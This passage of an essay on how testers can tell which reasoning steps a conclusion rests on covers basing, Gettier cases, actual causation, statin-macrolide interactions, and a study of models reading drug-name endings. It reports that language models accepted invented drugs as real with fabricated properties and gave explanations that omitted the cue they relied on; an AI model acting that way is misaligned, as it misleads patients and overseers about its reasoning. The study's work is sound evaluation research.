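Some philosophers think a reason can be the basis of a belief without causing it. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client has committed seven murders and is accused of an eighth. The lawyer reads in the cards that his client is innocent of the eighth, and believes it. He then finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. He recognises that it is good, but the crime is so horrible that only his faith in the cards can overcome his wish to see the case closed. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer had formed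 his belief solely from the cards.

If Lehrer is right, the trainee might pass too, provided he sees why a high anion gap supports his diagnosis. Goldman's view is more useful to a tester. The lawyer will judge his next client by the cards, and the trainee will base his next diagnosis on the ambulance note. A test that passed either of them would not reveal this.

A tester can't determine which steps a conclusion rests on by asking the reasoner. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a "debasing demon" that leaves people with true beliefs and good reasons for them, but makes them hold those beliefs for other, bad reasons. These people may sincerely misreport what their beliefs rest on.

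The cardiologist's choice of drug may rest on what she once learned about the kidneys, or on having seen many patients improve. The same two possibilities arise when people forget why they believe something. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they still seem justified in believing it. One explanation is that the belief still rests on the original reason. Another is that it now rests on something else, such as their experience that facts they feel sure of usually turn out to be true.

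A case where the kidney mechanism and the usual association between swollen ankles and diuretics lead to different decisions would help show which one the cardiologist is using. Some blood-pressure drugs make the ankles swell because fluid leaks out of small vessels, without the kidneys retaining salt, and a diuretic does little for this kind of swelling. If she doesn't prescribe a diuretic for such a patient, her knowledge of the kidneys is probably still guiding her. If she does, she may be relying on the association. But she might also withhold the diuretic because she follows a clinical rule about those drugs, so withholding it doesn't prove that she used the mechanism.

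### Using a good reason badly

Turri argues that having good reasons for a belief and basing it on them is still not enough to justify it. Two more of his jurors know that the defendant had a motive and had threatened the victim, that witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were on the weapon. Miss Proper concludes that he is guilty because these facts make it very likely. Miss Improper draws the same conclusion from the same facts, but she thinks they make his guilt very likely because of a tea-leaf reading. Her belief is based on the right evidence, but she isn't justified in holding it.

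A critic could object that Miss Improper based her belief partly on the tea leaves. Turri therefore gives an example in which two men use the same premises. Both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Mr. Ponens infers by ordinary logic that the Spurs will win. Mr. Lacy infers it by a rule that lets him derive any conclusion from any two premises.

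Turri doesn't offer this as a testing problem, but it shows why a tester needs a range of cases to find out how a reasoner uses a step. On this one question, Ponens and Lacy write down the same premises and the same conclusion. If the first premise becomes "the Spurs will lose if they play the Pistons", Ponens will change his prediction, but nothing in Lacy's rule requires Lacy to change his.

### A right answer through a false step

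The lawyer who read the wrong date had good reason to trust the file. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) uses examples of this kind to argue that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city Smith chooses at random. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's conclusion is true.

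The lawyer's prediction has the same structure. Either a late filing or the absence of a duty would defeat the claim. He predicts that it will fail because it was filed late. It was filed on time, but it fails anyway because there was no duty. Legal conclusions often have several possible grounds, any one of which is enough, so a test that scores only the final answer will sometimes give credit to an answer based on a factual mistake.

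An obvious remedy, which support includes, is to require that the reasoner rely on no false step, or "false lemma". A strict version of this requirement would fail too many people. Suppose the young woman's sodium was really 136 but the laboratory reported 135. Her true anion gap was 27, so the physician who calculated 26 relied on a false number. The error is harmless because both results are far above the threshold of 12.

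A tester can handle such errors by correcting the step and checking whether it still supports the conclusion. The corrected gap still supports its conclusion, but the corrected filing date doesn't. The same check works for simplified mechanisms, which are false in detail but often accurate enough for the decision.

### An association that works in one clinic

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The clinic doctor's method has produced only correct diagnoses so far, so a reliabilist could call them justified whether or not she knows what a ketone is. This fits how people treat expertise, since they rarely ask a doctor who is always right for the theory behind her diagnoses.

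The same method is reliable in one set of cases and unreliable in another. For example, some older patients with very high blood sugar will have the hyperosmolar state instead of ketoacidosis. Reliabilism doesn't specify which set of cases to use, which philosophers call the generality problem. Under the range criterion, the tester must choose a set and state it. "She uses blood sugar correctly" then becomes "she uses it correctly for the patients of this clinic", and a hospital that wants to hire her can see that the claim doesn't cover its own patients.

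Claims about the inside of language models have the same limit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an ablation which changes a model's behaviour supports a conclusion about the prompts and kind of intervention tested, but doesn't show that the same part of the model will matter for new prompts. They also distinguish average effects over many prompts from claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt, which they consider largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. A claim about what a single answer was based on is of this second kind.

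### The argument from removal

A tester who can't observe the basis usually tries to infer it from dependence. The inference goes like this:

1. If a reasoner used a step to reach an answer, the answer depended on the step.
2. If the answer depended on the step, removing the step would have changed the answer.
3. Removing the step didn't change the answer.
4. So the reasoner didn't use the step.

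David Hume wrote in 1748 that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a very similar dispositional account of basing, in which your belief rests on a reason if you are disposed to revise or give up the belief when you lose the reason.

The argument from removal fails when a decision is overdetermined. If either of the judge's two grounds had been missing, he would still have dismissed the claim on the other. The argument therefore implies that he used neither ground, even though they were his only reasons for dismissing the claim.

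A person can base a belief on two reasons even when either would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where either the four corner legs or the middle leg alone could hold the table up. Removing the middle leg wouldn't make the table fall, but that leg was still supporting it.

The problem is that "depended" has a different meaning in each premise. In the first it means that the step contributed to the answer, and in the second it means that the answer couldn't have been reached without the step. A step can contribute to an answer even if something else would have led to the same answer in its absence.

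### Testing a step while blocking the other routes

To fix this, the tester sets up the case so that nothing else can make up for the loss. The investor's claim is valid in every respect except the date, and the tester changes the date to see whether the ruling changes.

Here are the rulings of three judges on four versions of the claim:

| Sued after | Duty owed? | Correct ruling | Judge who uses both grounds | Judge who uses only the date | Judge who uses only the duty |
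|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | No | Dismiss | Dismiss | Dismiss | Dismiss |
| 5 years | No | Dismiss | Dismiss | Allow | Dismiss |
| 7 years | Yes | Dismiss | Dismiss | Dismiss | Allow |
| 5 years | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Changing the date distinguishes the judge who uses both grounds from the one who ignores the date only when a duty is owed. In that case, the change alters the first judge's ruling but not the second's. When no duty is owed, it alters neither ruling.

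Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, built this idea into a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. They describe a situation with variables and equations, so that for the judge

dismissed = late OR no duty

The late filing is an actual cause of the dismissal if it meets three conditions:

1. The investor did sue late, and the judge did dismiss the claim.
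2. There is some setting of the other variables (here, that a duty existed) in which changing the date changes the ruling. In that setting, leaving the date alone must also leave the ruling alone, even if the tester returns any of the other variables to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. "She sued late and somebody sneezed" doesn't qualify.

Halpern and Pearl give the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. If either match alone could have burned the forest down, neither is a cause under the but-for test. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, each match is a cause, because the fire would have depended on it if the other match had not been dropped.

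McCain uses a similar method for beliefs. He supposes that all the other direct causes of a belief have no effect, and requires that the remaining reasons be enough to sustain the belief.

The definition of actual causation is still in dispute. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, including several revisions by Pearl and Halpern. Beckers had earlier formalised the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for cases with several sufficient causes. On that test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result. The late filing counts as a cause because it was sufficient alone, so the tester doesn't need to imagine that a duty existed.

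### What blocking costs

The tester has to know the other routes before blocking them. This is possible for the investor's claim, where the law lists four conditions. It is much harder for a diagnosis, because a physician may rely on a smell, a remembered patient or a note from the ambulance crew. If the tester overlooks a route, the answer can stay the same because of that route, making a step the reasoner used appear unused.

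Even with a complete list of derivations, the work of isolating one grows quickly with their number. The legal cases in *HOLogicBench* average about nine derivations each. A tester may be able to block the other eight with a single set of changes, but derivations often share steps, so blocking one may break the one under test. Finding a combination that works could mean trying up to 2⁸, or 256, ways of blocking some of the eight and leaving the others open.

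Blocking also makes cases less realistic. To isolate the fruity breath as evidence of ketoacidosis, a tester would have to describe a patient whose breath smells of acetone but whose blood results are normal or missing. A physician might reasonably suspect a laboratory error or ask for another test. The physician's response would show how she handles an odd case, which may differ from how she reached the original diagnosis.

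### When blocking gives the wrong verdict

Suppose another judge always checks the date first and considers the duty only if the investor sued in time. His rulings on the four versions are identical to those of the judge who uses both grounds, but he never considered the duty on the original claim. If a tester blocked the date, this judge would then consider the duty, and the tester would wrongly conclude that he had also used it on the original claim.

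Halpern and Pearl discuss a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a model that records only who threw, they play the same role and both count as causes. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's didn't, and when they hold that fact fixed, the bottle's breaking no longer appears to depend on his throw.

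They conclude that a model distinguishes the real cause from an idle backup only if it includes something that differs between the two. In court, this might be the side on which a bullet entered the body. For the judge, it could be a note showing that he stopped after checking the date. The table of rulings doesn't contain this information, so a tester who has only the table can't rule out that one ground was a backup.

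Blocking can also give credit to a precaution that had no effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example in which a bodyguard has put an antidote in a man's coffee, but an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison it, and the man survives. If the assassin had used the poison, the man's survival would have depended on the antidote, so the earlier definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival, though most people would say it wasn't.

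Halpern's revision allows a tester to hold other variables only at their actual values. The antidote is therefore no longer a cause, because there was no poison. But the late filing also stops being a cause of the dismissal, because there was no duty and the tester can no longer assume one. Halpern calls the late filing "part of a cause" instead, because the judge would have ruled differently only if both grounds had been absent.

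This label is too broad for a verifier. The antidote is also part of a cause, together with the assassin's change of heart, so the label doesn't distinguish a ground the judge relied on from a precaution that had no effect. Adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison solves the problem under either definition, because the antidote neutralised none. The tester again needs to know what happened on the way to the result.

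A counterfactual test can reverse the direction of an argument. Marshall Swain proposed that a belief can also be based on a reason that didn't cause it, if that reason would have caused it in the absence of the actual cause. Joseph Tolliver replied with the example of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time the pendulum takes to complete a swing. She also knows how to calculate length from period. If the measurement were removed but both beliefs remained, her belief about the period would support her belief about the length. Swain's test therefore counts the period as a basis for the length, although she inferred the period from the length. By the same test, a medical reasoner who infers ketones from acidosis could appear to have inferred acidosis from ketones.

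Finally, blocking doesn't detect false steps. The lawyer with the wrong date would pass, because he responds to dates as he should once a duty exists. A tester has to check separately whether the step is true.

### Whether the purpose should decide

People verify intermediate steps for different purposes. A hospital may want to predict when a diagnostic method will fail, a patient or litigant may want reasons for a decision, and an auditor may want to know what a model relies on. Each purpose may seem to need its own criterion.

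To predict the clinic doctor's errors, the hospital mainly needs evidence from the range of patients she will see. If she will never see a different kind of patient, her errors don't depend on whether she understands ketones. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges research on the internals of models by measurable results instead of by whether it explains the models' behaviour. They accept judging research this way but argue that causal analysis is still needed to say when those results should carry over to new conditions.

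A patient needs the stated reason to support the diagnosis, because a false or irrelevant reason gives her nothing to check. It also matters to her whether that reason was the actual basis for the diagnosis. If the trainee tells her that he diagnosed ketoacidosis from her anion gap, she may assume that a normal gap would have changed his mind. A litigant is in a similar position, and in some settings the law requires the actual ground, as in *Chenery*. An auditor needs to know the actual basis most of all, because the aim is to find shortcuts before they cause errors.

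The theory of causation gives some support to this flexibility. Halpern and Pearl hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a model, whose variables someone has to choose. In their example, a hospital has 100 doctors, and one of them forgets to treat a patient assigned to him. Any of the other 99 could have given the medicine. Their failure to do so counts as a cause if the model includes variables for their actions, and otherwise it is part of the background. Halpern and Pearl see this as an advantage because it directs the argument to the choice of model, which is what people argue about in court anyway.

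In Halpern's forest fire example, the choice of variables changes what counts as a cause. Lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn the forest, so under his revised definition each is only part of a cause. If the model adds variables for whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match each become a cause. If it adds only the variable for the match acting alone, the lightning is the sole cause and the match isn't part of one. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, examines what makes a model appropriate.

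There are good reasons not to go further and let the purpose set the standard. A developer whose model fails an audit could then say that the model was only meant to predict well. Purposes also overlap. A patient wants reasons partly so that she can spot a mistake, and a hospital that wants predictions will want to know what they are based on as soon as its patient population changes. Finally, whether the trainee relied on the anion gap is a fact about the trainee that doesn't depend on why someone is asking.

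Halpern's example is compatible with that last objection. He uses different models to answer different questions, such as why the forest burned at all and why it burned the way it did. Once someone has chosen the question, the facts determine the answer. Purpose can therefore determine which criteria a reasoner has to meet, and in which cases, but it shouldn't determine whether the reasoner met them.

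A test of correct use only works if the tester states its purpose and the range of cases it covers before seeing the results. A clinic doctor can then pass a test of prediction for young people with type 1 diabetes and fail an audit of her reasoning, without contradiction. If the clinic starts to admit older patients, her pass no longer applies to all her patients.

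## When a drug-class association is sound and when it is a shortcut

The clinic doctor who diagnosed ketoacidosis from blood sugar used a rule that worked for her patients but would have failed elsewhere. Doctors use many such rules when they prescribe. A doctor who has never prescribed a particular penicillin still knows not to give it to someone with a severe penicillin allergy. This is a class association, which means inferring that something has a property because members of its category usually do. Some class associations have almost no exceptions, while others have many.

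### How drug names signal a class

A drug class is a group of drugs that share an important feature, such as their chemical structure, their target in the body or the condition they treat. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme the body needs to make it. Macrolides are antibiotics built around a large ring of atoms, and they stop bacteria from making proteins.

A drug's name often shows its class. The World Health Organization standardises many name endings to indicate class, as Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in a Name?*, a study of how language models interpret drug names. The ending "-cillin" marks a penicillin, and "-vastatin" marks a statin. These endings are much better evidence of class than a chance resemblance between words, but a reader has to know how much of the ending counts. Nystatin ends in "-statin" but not "-vastatin", and it treats fungal infections,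 not high cholesterol. Daptomycin ends in "-mycin", like the macrolides clarithromycin and azithromycin, but belongs to another class of antibiotics.

### When a class effect is good evidence

A class effect is a property that a drug has because of what it shares with the rest of its class. Inferring a property from a drug's class is most reliable when the property follows from whatever defines the class. A new statin will almost certainly lower cholesterol, because statins are defined by their ability to block an enzyme the body uses to make it. The inference is weaker for properties that vary within the class, such as how a drug affects the breakdown of other drugs.

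The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves prescribing information, relies on class effects when it has no data on a particular drug. According to *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, the FDA's 2023 label for a common statin, there is no information on whether simvastatin passes into breast milk. Another statin does pass into breast milk, and all statins reduce cholesterol production, so the FDA advises women who take simvastatin not to breastfeed.

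The FDA does the same in *ZITHROMAX (azithromycin)*, a label from July 2026. Nobody has specifically studied how azithromycin interacts with digoxin, colchicine or phenytoin, but other macrolides have caused drug interactions, so the FDA recommends careful monitoring until there is more evidence. Researchers have studied azithromycin with the statin atorvastatin. They found almost no effect on the amount of atorvastatin in the blood, and the FDA recommends no change of dose.

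A class association is therefore a reasonable default that specific evidence can replace. A verifier should accept "other macrolides interact, so watch the patient" for azithromycin with phenytoin. It shouldn't accept "other macrolides interact, so reduce the dose" for azithromycin with atorvastatin, because researchers have tested that combination directly.

### Simvastatin with three other drugs

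Suppose a patient who takes simvastatin needs another drug for an infection. The main danger works like this:

1. An enzyme called CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin.
2. Some drugs strongly inhibit this enzyme, so more simvastatin stays in the body.
3. High levels of simvastatin can damage muscle. In the severe form, rhabdomyolysis, the damage can injure the kidneys and occasionally kill.

The risk of muscle damage rises with the drug level. In clinical studies, about 0.03% of patients taking 20 mg a day developed it, compared with 0.61% of those taking 80 mg.

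If the new drug is clarithromycin, the class association and the enzyme mechanism lead to the same conclusion. Clarithromycin is a macrolide, and "macrolides are dangerous with simvastatin" is a common rule. Clarithromycin is also a strong inhibitor of CYP3A4, and the FDA tells doctors not to combine it with simvastatin.

Azithromycin is also a macrolide, but it has little effect on CYP3A4. Its label lists no study with simvastatin, so the evidence comes from other drugs that CYP3A4 breaks down. In a study of 12 people, azithromycin multiplied total exposure to atorvastatin by 1.01, where 1 means no effect. For midazolam, a sedative researchers often use to measure CYP3A4 activity, the figure was 1.26.

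The correct answer is that azithromycin has no strong enzyme effect and the combination isn't banned, but "no risk" would go too far. *Drug Interactions between atorvastatin and Zmax*, a Drugs.com page, lists azithromycin with atorvastatin as a moderate interaction and tells patients to watch for muscle pain. The page is weak evidence because it doesn't explain the risk, but a tester shouldn't mark a model down for mentioning that risk.

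A rule about macrolides would miss itraconazole because it is an azole antifungal, even though it strongly inhibits CYP3A4. In a study reported on the simvastatin label, itraconazole raised simvastatin exposure about 13-fold. The FDA also forbids this combination.

The simvastatin label also has different rules for drugs within other classes. Verapamil and amlodipine are both calcium channel blockers, but the maximum daily dose of simvastatin is 10 mg with verapamil and 20 mg with amlodipine. The FDA forbids simvastatin with gemfibrozil, a fibrate used to treat high blood fats, but allows it with other fibrates if the benefit outweighs the risk.

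Someone who relies only on the enzyme will also make mistakes. Gemfibrozil is dangerous with simvastatin, but the FDA doesn't list it among the strong CYP3A4 inhibitors. The antibiotic daptomycin can damage muscle on its own, as simvastatin can, and the FDA suggests pausing simvastatin during daptomycin treatment. Someone who assumed that a drug is safe with simvastatin because it doesn't block CYP3A4 would miss both dangers. Reasoning from a named mechanism can still be a shortcut, because that mechanism may be only one of several that cause the same harm.

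### Why a short answer isn't necessarily a shortcut

A drug-class association is a shortcut if it fails when only one of the cue and the real reason is present, regardless of how long the reasoning is.

Two pharmacists might both write "macrolide, stop the simvastatin" on a prescription for clarithromycin. The first would still allow azithromycin with simvastatin, because she knows that this macrolide barely affects the enzyme that breaks simvastatin down. The second has taken a shortcut by assuming that all macrolides raise simvastatin levels, and would stop simvastatin for any of them.

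A long explanation can contain the same shortcut. Suppose a model writes that azithromycin is a macrolide, that macrolides inhibit CYP3A4, that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, and that the patient should therefore avoid taking the two drugs together. The claim that macrolides inhibit CYP3A4 is a class association that is false for azithromycin, even though the explanation appears to give the full mechanism.

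A crude rule may still be a sensible policy. A hospital could decide to pause simvastatin during any short course of a macrolide, because a few days without a statin do little harm and a simple rule is easy to follow. A pharmacist who applied this policy to azithromycin would act correctly in that hospital, whatever she believed about its effect on the enzyme. To detect the shortcut, a tester should ask whether azithromycin raises simvastatin levels, as well as whether to pause simvastatin.

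### Memorised pairs and invented drugs

A model that answers correctly for all three drugs may not have used either the class or the enzyme. Labels, textbooks and interaction tables warn about simvastatin with clarithromycin and make the comparison with azithromycin, so the model could have memorised the answer for each pair. A memorised pair can be good evidence if it comes from a reliable source, and pharmacists routinely look up pairs in tables. But it doesn't help with a drug that isn't in the table.

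To tell whether a model is recalling a known interaction or reasoning from mechanism, a tester can invent a drug and supply its properties. The model can't have memorised an interaction involving a drug that nobody has written about. Suppose invented drug A is a macrolide that has no effect on CYP3A4, and invented drug B is an antibiotic of a new class that strongly inhibits CYP3A4. The tester asks whether each drug will raise the level of simvastatin.

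| Drug added to simvastatin | Correct answer | Macrolide rule | Enzyme mechanism | Memorised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin | Raises it | Raises it | Raises it | Raises it |
| Azithromycin | Little effect | Raises it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Itraconazole | Raises it | No warning | Raises it | Raises it |
| Drug A (macrolide, no inhibition) | No effect through the enzyme | Raises it | No effect through the enzyme | No answer |
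| Drug B (new class, strong inhibition) | Raises it | No warning | Raises it | No answer |

The itraconazole row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may have learned a separate rule that azole antifungals are dangerous with statins. That rule and one about macrolides would give the right answers for itraconazole and clarithromycin. Drug B avoids this problem because its class has no reputation for a model to rely on.

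A tester who invents a drug and states that it inhibits CYP3A4 also tells the model which property to consider. A correct answer then shows that the model can apply the mechanism when given the hint, but the model may still answer ordinary questions from memory. The tester can make the hint less obvious by adding several irrelevant properties, such as how long the drug stays in the body and whether patients should take it with food.

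### How much one correct answer is worth

A discriminating case is one in which two routes that usually agree give different answers. Azithromycin is a discriminating case for the macrolide rule and the enzyme mechanism, and clarithromycin isn't. Probability theory gives a way to measure the difference:

new odds = old odds × P(answer if the model uses the mechanism) ÷ P(answer if the model uses the shortcut)

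The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose models using the mechanism get 90% of discriminating cases right, and models using the shortcut get 20% right, perhaps by luck or because their training happened to cover an exception. Both kinds get 95% of ordinary cases right.

| Result | If mechanism | If shortcut | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on an ordinary case | 95% | 95% | 1, so no evidence |
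| Right on a discriminating case | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 for the mechanism |
| Wrong on a discriminating case | 10% | 80% | 8 to 1 for the shortcut |

If a tester starts with even odds on whether a model uses the mechanism or the shortcut, one correct answer about azithromycin makes the mechanism 4.5 times as likely as the shortcut, a probability of about 82%. A thousand correct answers about drugs like clarithromycin would not change the odds, because each one multiplies them by 1. A benchmark of ordinary cases can therefore show that a model is accurate without giving any evidence about how it reasons.

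Three correct answers on independent discriminating cases would multiply the odds by 4.5³, or about 91. Two correct answers and one wrong one would multiply them by only 4.5 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 2.5. Three differently worded questions about azithromycin aren't independent, since one memorised fact is enough to answer them all.

Whether a test case is useful depends on which explanations the tester is comparing. A model that had memorised the famous pairs might get azithromycin right 90% of the time, as often as one that reasoned from the mechanism, so a right answer wouldn't help the tester tell the two apart. If the memorising model had to guess about Drug A and was right half the time, a correct answer there would favour the mechanism by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. This is modest evidence, so the tester would need several invented drugs.

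The calculation also assumes that a model uses the same route every time. A model that used the mechanism for half the discriminating cases and the shortcut for the other half would get about 55% right. For such a model, it is more useful to find out which cases trigger each route than to label the model as using one or the other.

### Fictitious drugs with real endings

Mo and colleagues used invented names to test how much models infer from the ending of a drug's name. They started from the American Medical Association's list of 655 name parts, which gives an example drug and a class definition for each, and left out two with irregular formatting. They then invented two names for each of the 653 remaining example drugs. For ampicillin, these were "dimicillin", which has an invented beginning and a real ending, and "dimiglimto", in which both parts are invented. They searched Google to check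 that none of the names with real endings belonged to an existing drug.

The researchers tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and several smaller models trained for medicine. In the multiple-choice task, the models had to say what the drug is, choosing from the definition that fits the ending of the drug's name, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, they had to say whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a given condition. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each response treated the drug as real, and agreed with human annotators on about 92% of a sample of 300.

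A real ending made the models clearly more likely to accept an invented name as a drug. They accepted "dimicillin", and chose the penicillin definition for it, more often than they accepted or defined "dimiglimto". In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in larger models. In the open-ended task, two medical models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, often accepted real, half-invented and wholly invented names alike. Models also accepted "tablecillin", which joins the ending to an everyday word. When Mo and colleagues prompted the models to think before answering, the models rejected more of the fictitious drugs but also a few more real ones.

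Choosing the penicillin definition for "dimicillin" isn't obviously a mistake in reasoning, because a real drug with that name would very probably be a penicillin. The naming system exists to make that inference possible. The mistake is to be certain that the drug exists and then describe what it does. This was common. Among the responses that treated a fictitious drug with a real ending as real, only 1.8% of Gemini 3's expressed any uncertainty, compared with 27.1% of OLMo 3's and 33.6% of Meditron3's.

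The effect also varied between endings. Mo and colleagues tested each ending with ten invented beginnings on two models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The strongest effects often came from the endings of cancer drugs that block a particular protein. The paper's main text reports consistent effects for few endings, but an appendix describes them as widespread in OLMo, with a similar trend in Qwen, so it's unclear how general the result is.

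### Scores for the ending, the beginning and the whole name

Invented names show what a model does when the ending is its only clue. To study real drugs, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name and measured the probability the model gave to the definition that fits the ending (or to "yes" in the open-ended task). They call the ending the affix and the beginning the stem.

The calculation is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the probabilities are these:

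| Version of the name | Probability |
|---|---|
| Real stem and real affix | 0.90 |
| Invented stem, real affix | 0.70 |
| Real stem, invented affix | 0.25 |
| Both invented | 0.20 |

The total signal is the difference between the real name and the wholly invented one, 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Each score is a share of this total:

affix score = (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.71

stem score = (0.25 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.07

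holistic score = (0.90 − 0.70 − 0.25 + 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.21

The holistic score measures the gain that appears only when the correct stem and affix occur together, which suggests that the model recognises the particular drug. The three scores add up to 1, apart from rounding. Mo and colleagues repeated the calculation with ten invented variants of each name and averaged the results. If the total signal wasn't reliably above 0.1, they classified the drug as "no signal". Otherwise they classified it by its highest score, as long as that score was at least 0.1 above the next. The drug in this example would count as affix-dependent.

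They did this for OLMo, Qwen and Meditron (a version of Qwen with further medical training), each with about seven billion parameters. The table shows how many of the 653 drugs fell into each category, with the count for the multiple-choice task before the slash and the count for the open-ended task after it.

| Category | OLMo | Qwen | Meditron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 115 / 172 | 157 / 187 | 152 / 97 |
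| Affix-dependent | 120 / 80 | 206 / 110 | 204 / 39 |
| Stem-dependent | 11 / 34 | 9 / 60 | 9 / 23 |
| Mixed | 23 / 33 | 31 / 38 | 46 / 20 |
| No signal | 384 / 334 | 250 / 258 | 242 / 474 |

"No signal" is the largest category in every column because the models often responded to a real drug much as they did to a wholly invented name. Among the remaining drugs, 45% to 51% are affix-dependent in the multiple-choice task, but only 22% to 28% are in the open-ended task. Mo and colleagues conclude that a drug name's ending "often" drives drug-related output. For these three models, that conclusion is fair when the task is choosing a definition, but less so when it is judging a treatment.

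Accuracy in the multiple-choice task barely reflected the difference. OLMo gave the correct definition the highest probability for 86.6% of affix-dependent drugs and 88.2% of holistic drugs. For Qwen, the figures were 92.8% and 93.2%. The likelihood ratios predict this result. The wrong definitions came from unrelated drugs, so the ending was enough to identify the right one, and knowing the drug gave a model little advantage.

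The training data may explain part of the pattern. Mo and colleagues counted how often each drug appeared in the text used to train OLMo. Holistic scores tended to be higher for common drugs, and affix scores in the multiple-choice task tended to be higher for rare ones, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.2 in either direction. People also rely on the class when they don't know the drug.

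### What the affix score can't tell apart

A high affix score shows that the ending is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model lacks or ignored knowledge of the particular drug. Suppose a model knows ampicillin well and would also recognise any word ending in "-cillin" as a penicillin. It might give the correct definition a probability of 0.95 for ampicillin, 0.90 for "dimicillin" and 0.20 for the two names with an invented ending. The affix score would be (0.90 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 0.93, even though the model knows the drug.

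The model's answer is overdetermined, like the ruling of the judge who had two grounds for dismissing the investor's claim. Either of two routes would be enough to produce the answer, but the test gives credit for only one. To find out whether the model also uses information about the drug itself, a tester has to ask about something that distinguishes that drug from others whose names have the same ending.

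Mo and colleagues report that in some open-ended answers, OLMo gave a drug the properties of others with the same ending. It described antazoline, an antihistamine, as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is true of naphazoline. It also attributed trials and effects of other "-ciclib" cancer drugs to seliciclib. Antazoline and seliciclib both had high affix scores. Antazoline's was 2.27, which is possible because, on average, the model was more willing to accept an invented name ending in "-azoline" than the real name.

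These are clear examples of a shortcut, because the ending led the model to make false claims about a real drug. But the paper gives only two of them, alongside two drugs with high holistic scores that it reports as correctly described. Even this contrast is imperfect, because the response about one of those two drugs, zolpidem, mentions an extended-release version called "Zolpimistine", which doesn't appear to exist.

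Mo and colleagues also checked 70 responses in which models treated fictitious drugs as real. In 31%, every claim came from real drugs, and another 47% mixed such claims with made-up ones. The models often treated the invented name as another name for an existing drug and described that drug.

### How often the models mentioned the ending

If a model relies on a drug name's ending, a reader would want its explanation to include this. Mo and colleagues asked the three models to explain their multiple-choice answers about 70 affix-dependent drugs and an invented version of each. Two annotators then checked which explanations referred to the ending.

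| Model | Real names: correct definition | Of these, mentioned the ending | Invented names: fitting definition | Of these, mentioned the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 56 | 3 | 26 | 12 |
| Qwen | 51 | 3 | 41 | 8 |
| Meditron | 65 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

For real drugs, the models mentioned the ending of the drug's name in only 7 of 172 explanations. Mo and colleagues call these explanations after-the-fact rationalisations. This is plausible, but if the models also knew the drugs, an explanation based on that knowledge might be incomplete rather than false.

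The invented names give better evidence because their endings are the only real clue to the drug class. An explanation of why "dimicillin" is a penicillin is therefore incomplete if it doesn't mention "-cillin". Qwen left the ending out in 33 of 41 cases and Meditron in 40 of 42, while OLMo mentioned it almost half the time.

### What happened inside the models

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the models a drug name's ending has its effect. They chose 168 cases with 56 endings and ran OLMo and Qwen on wholly invented names. They inserted a single activation from a run on a name with a real ending, and measured how much the probability of the answer that fits that ending rose.

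The effect was strong at the last token of the drug's name in the early and middle layers (roughly 2 to 10), and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. This suggests that the models first combine the ending with the rest of the name, then use the result to choose an answer. The effect was much weaker when the inserted activity came from a name in which only the beginning was real.

For affix-dependent drugs, inserting activity from an invented name with the real ending worked almost as well as inserting activity from the drug's full name. For holistic drugs, the full name had a consistently larger effect. These internal results agree with the scores but have the same limitation. They can show that the ending is sufficient, but they can't rule out that the model also encodes information about the specific drug.

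In OLMo, the researchers also searched for a single direction in the activations that controls the behaviour, a fixed pattern of change that they could add or subtract. The strongest was around layers 7 to 10. Adding it at layer 8 made the model reject 84% of the invented names it had strongly accepted, and subtracting it made the model accept 76% of those it had strongly rejected. A random direction had almost no effect.

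They interpret this direction as controlling how much the model relies on the ending. But they found it by comparing invented names the model accepted with names it rejected, all with the same ending, so the direction could instead represent whether the model treats a name as a real drug. The steering results fit both interpretations. Testing two real drugs with the same ending but different effects would help show which is right.

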